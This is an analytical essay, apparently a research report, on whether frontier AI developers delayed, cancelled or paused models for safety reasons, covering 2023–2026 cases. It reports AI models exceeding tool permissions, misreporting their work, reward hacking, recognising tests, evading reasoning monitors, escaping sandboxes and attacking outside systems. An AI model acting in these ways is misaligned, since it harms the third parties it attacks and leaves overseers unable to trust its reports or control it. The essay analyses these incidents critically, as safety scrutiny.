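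That choice may well have been right. Moderates don't predict that a developer will withdraw a product whenever someone asks, and a flaw that also affects many older models is a poor reason to recall a new one. Amazon's involvement makes it harder to be cynical about the government's side, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from the suspension. An independent judgement would be the strongest evidence for Anthropic's view, but Anthropic offers only its own report that testers at the Commerce Department agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

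Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out justifying a release by comparing it with rivals' models, but in June 2026 the company defended Fable 5 by saying that its safeguards reduced the risk to about that of models already on sale. If every developer reasons this way, the overall danger can rise even if each release is no worse than the last, because each one becomes part of the comparison for the next.

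The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to actively look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interferes more often with ordinary programming. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), so any limit that followed was only partly voluntary.

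OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber features when it released the model in September, and it tightened its cyber safeguards again for GPT-6.2 in November. The company warned that the new safeguards might interfere with some vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). This made the model somewhat less useful to security professionals, who are a small part of OpenAI's market. Scarce computing power is an unlikely explanation for the November restriction, because OpenAI cut Astra's price for developers on the same day, and a company short of capacity would not normally try to attract more use. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models need less output to do the same work, which might allow a company to cut prices even when capacity is short, but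 would not explain why it blocked questions about hacking.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer giving up a finished model. The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to work much better without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not launch the model. The announcement came the day before its annual developer conference, and developers had expected major news, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*.

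The problem came partly from changes that made the model better. OpenAI had designed it to work more independently and keep going when it met an obstacle, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). In tests it sometimes went too far, trying to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was also more likely than its predecessor to mislead people about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. If Jain's wording is accurate, the model failed only narrowly and OpenAI still cancelled a major release.

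A sceptic could call this ordinary quality control. A business that lets an AI agent manage its files wants one that respects permissions and reports honestly, so a model that does neither is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI's agents had also recently got into government websites and an Australian health database, and another incident would have been very embarrassing. Shah expected this kind of self-interested care. Concern for safety favoured the same decision, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered most.

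The cost of the cancellation depended on what OpenAI could sell instead. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation. Suppose Calder, the invented developer, sells $1 billion worth of AI services a week and a new model would raise this by 3%. If Calder cancels the model and needs five weeks to finish a replacement, it loses about $150 million. If it had no older model to sell, it would lose $5 billion over the same five weeks. OpenAI's real figures may be quite different, but being able to keep selling Astra must have spared it most of the loss. OpenAI was also free to continue development and could reuse the cancelled model's base for further training, so it didn't waste everything it had spent.

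OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2, on 17 November. Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI would have launched GPT-6.1. Models stay at the top of Epoch's index for a median of seven weeks, so at the upper end of that range, OpenAI could have missed a typical model's entire time in the lead. OpenAI advertised that GPT-6.2 beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading two days later.

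The safety report for GPT-6.2 makes the cancellation harder to interpret. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, but then released GPT-6.2, which was also worse than GPT-6 Astra in this respect.

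OpenAI may still have applied the same standard both times. To use invented figures, if GPT-6.1 misled people in 10% of difficult tasks, GPT-6.2 in 3% and GPT-6 Astra in 2%, a 5% limit would block only GPT-6.1. Failing to mention an obstacle may also be less serious than falsely claiming to have done something. But a company under pressure could have relaxed the limit between the two decisions, and the result would look much the same from outside. Scores for all three models on the same tests, with a limit fixed beforehand, would show whether the standard had changed.

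Other findings in the report are more worrying. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading programs that monitor its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading as models improve, similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. He credits the company with admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, and with adding monitoring, but doubts these measures would be enough when it mattered most.

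The delay was short, as pessimists expected, and the replacement came at a convenient time to upstage Anthropic. But moderates can point out that customers would have paid for GPT-6.1 and never got it. The cancellation is therefore evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch for safety when an older model is selling well and a better one is a few weeks away. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone the general release of some of its frontier models could become a harder test, because it set no end date. How much Anthropic gives up will depend on how long it waits and what its rivals release in the meantime.

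### Decisions that nobody reports

In four of the eleven cases, developers ignored a warning and launched, and in four others they voluntarily delayed, limited or cancelled a release. The other three don't fit either group. Anthropic released Opus 4 with more protection than it had shown to be necessary, the government forced the suspension of Fable 5, and GPT-6.2 had a stricter safeguard and a worse test result. These counts don't show that developers hold back about half the time.

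An unannounced delay is easy to miss. If Calder's engineers ask for two more weeks to repair a filter and the company has never announced a release date, customers see only a model that appears in June. Developers have a reason to advertise their caution, because it impresses recruits and regulators. But if they advertise a particular delay, they also reveal to rivals that a model exists and has a problem, so a manager may prefer to say nothing. The most thorough caution is even harder to see, because a company that abandons a dangerous design before naming it has no product to cancel.

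Quiet shortcuts are also easy to miss. Outsiders learned about the GPT-4o tests because employees took the risk of talking. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to free their workers from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public. Other shortcuts come to light when millions of people see the product go wrong, as happened with the Bing chatbot and the flattering version of GPT-4o. If a company skips a test for biological weapons and no harm follows, it will probably never have to explain the decision.

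How far the known cases mislead depends on which kind of decision stays hidden more often. Suppose outsiders learn of half of all delays and a tenth of all shortcuts. The four known cases of each would then imply 8 delays and 40 shortcuts. If the rates were reversed, they would imply 40 delays and 8 shortcuts. Nobody knows the real rates, and they probably differ between companies, so a company with talkative employees will seem more reckless than one whose employees keep quiet.

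Developers could make the count more reliable by giving an outside auditor their planned release dates and test schedules in advance. The auditor could publish any changes a year later, when they would no longer be useful to competitors. Developers would then get credit for frequent safety delays and would have to explain repeated cuts to testing, such as shortening a six-week test to six days.

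## Departures of safety staff as evidence

An auditor can check a serious test schedule only if somebody inside the company insisted on one. If Calder's managers want to launch a model that isn't ready, restraint depends on an employee, usually in safety, who will tell them so and whom they can't easily ignore. When safety staff leave, or stay but lose every argument, the company may still have a written policy but nobody with the standing to enforce it.

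Pessimists expect the people who ask for expensive precautions to lose those arguments, give up and leave, and their replacements to ask for less. Moderates also expect turnover, but they think companies have a reason to show restraint because good engineers are hard to replace. They therefore expect companies to grant some expensive requests to keep staff, and to give real authority to the successors of those who leave anyway. Since both forecasts predict resignations, the useful details are what the person who left had asked for, how the company responded, and who took over the job.

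### The 20% pledge and the end of Superalignment

OpenAI lost its first large group of safety-minded staff in 2020 and 2021, when Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that they cited concerns about governance. Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, were also among the staff who compiled memos about Altman's conduct. The New Yorker, quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), called these "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The departure of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with fewer people who wanted restraint and with a new developer to race against.

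In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got anything close to that. The team had to rely on the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share was about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

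The pledge was loosely worded. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and most of the rest in the final year. Under the last reading, the share that the New Yorker reported could have been on schedule. But OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, and it didn't offer this or any other defence when Kahn asked for comment. The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later tripled, even the most generous reading would have required less than 7% of it.

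Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike made the same complaint under his own name. Chips that run alignment experiments can't train or serve a product at the same time, so promising them to alignment research was one of the most expensive commitments any developer made. OpenAI seems to have treated it as optional, as pessimists would expect.

Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. After OpenAI's staff rebelled and Altman returned, Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work. According to the sources, nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it more chips. Five sources said the shortage got worse after that. Another said it had existed from the beginning. If so, Sutskever's standing as a co-founder had not been enough to prevent it.

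Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quotes Sutskever's farewell, in which he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. OpenAI reassigned the team's roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and said they would emphasize testing models in development much more than theories about future ones.

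Lawfare published the harshest interpretation, that OpenAI was apparently no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered whether alignment researchers might do better inside the wider research department than in a separate team, though he granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. A reorganisation can improve safety work, but this one followed months in which managers refused the team's requests for chips, so it is hard to see it as simply a better way to organise work the company valued.

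### Kokotajlo's count

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he quit in April 2024. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August. John Schulman, a co-founder, was among those who had left. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up", but he couldn't speak for all of them.

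Kokotajlo's figure was his own count as a former insider, and Goldman doesn't report how he decided whom to include. In May, Kahn had put the Superalignment team alone at about 25 people, so either people left very fast over the summer or the two numbers cover different groups. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who remained had moved to other teams, where they could do similar work. An OpenAI spokesperson did not address the count in reply, but said the company was proud of how safe and capable its AI systems were and confident in its scientific approach to risk.

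Kokotajlo's count needs to be compared with ordinary turnover, because people often leave technology companies. Suppose that 30% of OpenAI's safety staff would leave in an ordinary year. About six of the 30 would then have left in eight months, but Kokotajlo counted 14. Ordinary turnover would have to be about 70% a year to produce that many. If his count is even roughly right, turnover was unusually high. But a single dispute can lead to a dozen departures, because a team's members have less reason to stay once its leaders have left and the company has broken it up. The 14 departures were therefore not independent judgments of OpenAI.

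### What leavers were free to say

Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI would lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. If they signed, OpenAI could still take back the shares if they broke the agreement or acknowledged that the clause existed. Piper made the terms public in May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, and that it was already changing the paperwork.

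A threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out, so silence or a warm farewell from people who left before then is weak evidence that they were content. Sutskever may well have meant his farewell, but an executive with a fortune in company shares had little reason to write anything else.

In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

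- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- to provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against employees who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Six of the letter's signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories did not accuse any company of releasing a particular dangerous model. They wanted employees to be able to object without resigning, which would also give outsiders better evidence than resignations do.

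### Later reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI has since broken up at least two more teams, and possibly a third.

| Team | Its work | When it ended | What happened to the work or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling superintelligent AI | May 2024 | Moved into wider research |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | October 2024 | Economists moved to the chief economist, others to various teams |
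| Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission and checking that the company followed it | Early 2026 | Seven people moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | July 2026, though OpenAI denies it | Separate leaders for each kind of risk |

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, wrote when he resigned that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns* (2024) reports that he left mainly because he could do more useful research elsewhere, wanted to be less biased, and had accomplished what he set out to do. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* adds that he had lacked time for some important topics and found it hard to be impartial inside a company. Most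 of these reasons would apply to a policy researcher at any large developer. A colleague who left afterwards cited both his departure and the disbanding of the team.

The disbanding of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is the weakest example for pessimists. OpenAI formed the team in 2024 largely to explain its mission to employees and the public, according to Data Phoenix. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". He had left OpenAI by August.

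The changes of summer 2026 affected people much closer to release decisions. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July as OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI disputed this in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Heidecke's successor, Saachi Jain. The two accounts differ mainly over whether this arrangement still counts as a team. It might put risk analysts closer to the engineers who build the models, but it also makes it harder for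 outsiders to know who is responsible for the overall judgement.

Heidecke's exit looks less unusual beside the other departures that year. TNW cites Business Insider's count of 12 executives who had left by August, including the heads of revenue and applications, whose jobs were unrelated to safety. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), one source said colleagues saw the departures as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Money may also have made leaving easier. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) cites two former employees who said many people had made around $10 million by selling shares back to the company.

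Two months after the reported end of Preparedness, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain publicly explained why it had failed. Outsiders don't know whether she made the decision to cancel or only announced it. Still, the cancellation is evidence against the simplest pessimist view, that a company that breaks up its safety teams has nobody left who can stop a launch.

### Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind

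Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, resigned on 9 February 2026. His resignation letter warned that "the world is in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including inside Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

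Anthropic's rewritten safety policy, without its general promise to pause, took effect 15 days later. Sharma named no decision that he objected to in his letter, so it doesn't establish a connection between the two events. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, found the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" and noted that people sometimes use public resignations to advertise their next venture. That explanation doesn't fit Sharma very well, since he said he hoped to study poetry.

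PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* lists three other people who had recently left Anthropic and apparently stayed in or around the industry. One of them, the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro, went to OpenAI to run Preparedness. A tally of departures across the industry would include his move as a loss, even though OpenAI gained a safety researcher.

Jacob Coxon's resignation that September drew far more attention, but he trained models and did not work on safety. He judged both companies reckless, but his description of them is more useful than that verdict. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. His account of OpenAI matches Yudkowsky and Soares's view that developers don't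 really feel the danger, whereas the people he describes at Anthropic do feel it and race anyway.

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how distrust of competitors can weaken restraint. He led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August 2026, and he still thinks the company selects for altruistic people. But employees who believe that Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might let the company fall behind. If he is right, giving safety-minded people more influence won't necessarily produce more restraint, because some of them will use it to argue against waiting.

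Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, but he gives no retention figure. Low turnover would fit the moderates' view that careful employers keep good staff. It would fit Zarkesh's account equally well, because people who think their company must win have a strong reason to stay. Anthropic's approaching stock-market listing gave them another reason.

There is much less evidence about safety staff at the other developers. Two xAI co-founders quit within 24 hours of each other in February. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) grouped them with researchers who were raising alarms, but it reported no safety motive for either co-founder. It also included Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over its advertising plans. Demis Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August, and Forlini mentions no safety dispute there either. Safety staff at these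 companies may be more content, or reporters may cover them less.

### People who agree and stay

Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers publicly supported much of what Coxon had said, and both kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who had defended scaling policies in 2023, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

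People with nearly the same fears can therefore make opposite choices about leaving, so the number of resignations is a poor measure of how many employees are worried. Over 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter that July asking for ways to slow automated AI development, far more than have ever resigned in protest. Hubinger and Marks's criticism of the industry is also harder to dismiss as self-promotion, because they still depended on the industry for their salaries when they made it.

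Hubinger later clarified, in a post quoted by Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), that he thought the risk from present models was low and was worried about superintelligence. Similarly, Leike did not call GPT-4o dangerous, although he resigned in the week that OpenAI launched it after hurried tests. He complained about priorities, culture and computing power. His resignation is good evidence that people inside OpenAI disagreed about how much to give up for safety, and that his side was losing, but it does not show whether GPT-4o was safe to release.

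## Whether developers stopped training when risks were flagged

OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and still train its replacement, but a company that stops training lets its rivals gain on it in what they are competing over. If competition always overrides caution when caution would put a developer at a disadvantage, no leading developer would ever stop training.

### The pause letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included every major developer, and for governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the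 computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little.

No frontier developer announced a pause. In May, Google said it was training Gemini. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI that month. He had registered the company about two weeks before the letter appeared.

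Altman's reply to the pause letter is harder to classify. He said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, and in May he told a Senate committee that it had no plans to start within six months. OpenAI may therefore have done roughly what the signatories wanted without agreeing to, though if it had no larger training run ready, it gave up nothing by waiting. Altman also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and OpenAI kept building on GPT-4.

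The letter's failure is only mild evidence for the pessimists. No developer had just found a dangerous capability in its own model, and the signatories asked competitors to agree at once to something none of them had planned for. Moderates such as Hubinger had the more modest hope that companies would stop when their own tests alarmed them.

No frontier developer is known to have announced a halt in training for safety reasons before 2026. When OpenAI slowed work on a model that August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing work specifically because of a model's cyberattack capabilities. A developer may have paused earlier without disclosing it. Anthropic, for example, discarded three days of training in February 2026 and disclosed this only six months later.

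### What stopped in 2026

Most of the 2026 halts affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage that follows pre-training. The model attempts tasks in artificial settings called environments, such as a programming problem with a checker that scores the answer, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Models learn much of their ability to use tools and work alone this way. They can also learn to fool the checker, which researchers call reward hacking. A model in RL often runs code, so a gap in its sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it, may let it affect real computers.

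| When | What the developer stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid part of an RL run. | Signs of reward hacking | Three days of training lost |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments. | Faulty environments | About a month |
| Spring or early summer | OpenAI suspended internal use of a long-running model. | It got around restrictions. | Not stated |
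| Late July | OpenAI stopped RL on its latest models meant for release. | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI held back its largest RL run. | The same attack | Five and a half weeks at most |
| From 7 August | OpenAI stopped Astra work that missed its security requirements. | Possible Critical hacking ability | Different for each piece of work |
| August | Anthropic paused outside cyber tests and higher-risk RL environments. | Unauthorised access during tests | Several weeks |
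| September | OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. | Another sandbox escape | Up to 11 days |
| November | Anthropic put off pre-training its next model. | None, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

The companies made all of these decisions themselves and did not name the executives responsible in any of their posts about the halts. No outside body had the power to order a halt or decide when one should end.

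### Repairs before the summer

Anthropic described its first two measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. In February, its staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, had begun to address notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environments so that the model wouldn't learn the same habits again.

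By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. It also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. So it froze changes for about a month and rebuilt the system. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use and restored them only after fixing them.

Anthropic doesn't say that training stopped during the freeze, so the freeze counts as slowing down rather than stopping. But around the same time, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, shifted some researchers away from pre-training and RL, and paused most new product features. It gave up a lot without a public scandal forcing it to. It also had commercial reasons, since a model that cheats is a worse product and Anthropic had reason to fear that well-resourced attackers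 would steal this one.

A later experiment suggests that the delay was useful. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models behaved better in the same cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and it says that cheating in training is only one cause of such behaviour. Still, the result supports Christiano's view that even a short delay can be useful when researchers have real failures to study.

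OpenAI's first halt of the year involved a model that could work by itself for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model sometimes got around restrictions in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended internal access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then restored limited access. Restricting internal use directly slows a developer's own research, but only a limited number of people had been using this model, so the halt probably didn't slow OpenAI's research much.

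### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had escaped their sandbox and that hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls.

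The company then stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products had continued.

The largest run stayed on hold for longer. In August, OpenAI called the run "planned", but its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company "restarted" it on 28 August. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI interrupted the run or postponed its start. Interrupting it would probably have been more expensive, because the company would already have assigned chips and engineers to it.

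OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is very little for a company of this size, but it excludes the delayed research. The monitoring that OpenAI added may turn out to be the larger burden. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If Calder used a third of its chips for this kind of work, monitoring would take nearly 7% of its computing power, equivalent to switching off every chip for 24 days a year.

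### A written rule that took effect

The attack did not cause every halt that summer. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that it said had played no part in the attack. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI therefore had to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

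Eleven days later, "a significant number" of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. By 1 September it had concluded that the model was Critical.

This is the closest any developer has come to the kind of stop Hubinger described in 2023, one triggered by a capability threshold. OpenAI treated an uncertain result as a reason to stop, and it did not invoke the competitor clause in either of its posts. It stopped less than six months after Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

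But jobs that already met the new security standard could continue. OpenAI also took only 25 days to go from suspecting a Critical capability to declaring the safeguards good enough for release. Its evidence included a test based on the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, though a model can also behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI wanted to resume, and it designed the test, judged the result and made the decision itself.

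### Anthropic's pause in August

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and on 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute reported another. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. By the end of August the tests were running again and most RL had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

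The blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes Anthropic's pause as apparently smaller than OpenAI's two-week pause. That seems right, because a developer that pauses training only in its riskiest environments can keep training in the others.

Anthropic was also slow to mention its own pause. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. If Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and most RL had resumed by 31 August, it had probably started before that report. A reader that day would have thought that only OpenAI had stopped any training, though Anthropic may have meant that it didn't need to stop on the same scale. Anthropic later conceded that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe.

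The summer's events look a little like Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which one developer's failure leads the others to stop too. A rival learned of OpenAI's failure, found one of its own and paused some of the same kind of work, without a contract or regulator requiring it. The effect didn't spread far. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* notes that models from Google DeepMind and Meta had also been involved in breaches, but neither company is known to have halted training over them.

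### The broader pause in September

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI resumed its largest training run, another agent escaped its restrictions. The model, which was still in training and was supposed to have no internet access, reached a public chatbot and sent it at least 20 queries. OpenAI stopped that model's training run. It later decided to stop all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and announced the decision on 25 September.

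Reports differ on why OpenAI paused training. An Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), linked the pause to incidents over the summer that OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. OpenAI's report, quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, attributed the decision to the escape on 20 September.

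The September incident was much less serious than the July attack, but OpenAI stopped more of its work in response. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparedness work on AI self-improvement, as saying that "all inference" for its most capable models, meaning running them after or between rounds of training, remained stopped. For a short time, OpenAI couldn't use its best models to help build better ones. The other halts that summer had mostly allowed this. OpenAI also permanently abandoned training of the model that had escaped.

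The incident also raised doubts about the controls that OpenAI had introduced in August. Under those rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. In September a reviewer acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically, and Hindustan Times reports that someone took more than two hours to stop it by hand. OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The model did reach the internet, and the monitors' alert didn't help much because nobody acted on it in time.

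OpenAI would resume training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, wondered whether the company would look for the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this" and turn training back on. OpenAI did look beyond the original gap. It had teams of AI agents try to escape and fixed several previously unknown weaknesses they found.

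OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with internet access barred, but didn't say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on the September announcement had reason to think the pause was still in force. The company says the pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts from the escape itself, when only one run had stopped. If OpenAI stopped everything else on the day of the announcement, the broader pause lasted six days.

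Nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that its systems were safe enough for training to resume. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

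It is also hard to tell whether rivals gained from these pauses. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting its largest run, so the summer halt can't have delayed its products for long. Anthropic had paused some of its own training in August, which would have reduced any advantage it got from OpenAI's delay. The lead also changes so often that a better model from a rival in October would be weak evidence that the September pause had mattered.

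### Calls to slow down together

Anthropic's August post distinguishes two kinds of "pacing". Within a company, it means putting safety before speed when the two conflict. Across the industry, it means arrangements that protect careful developers from less careful ones, and these need the cooperation of competitors and governments.

Much of the public argument that autumn was about the second kind. Axios reported that the frontier companies had jointly signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic said only that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed. The letter was probably the employees' letter from July. An employee's signature is good evidence of that employee's views, but it doesn't commit the company to anything.

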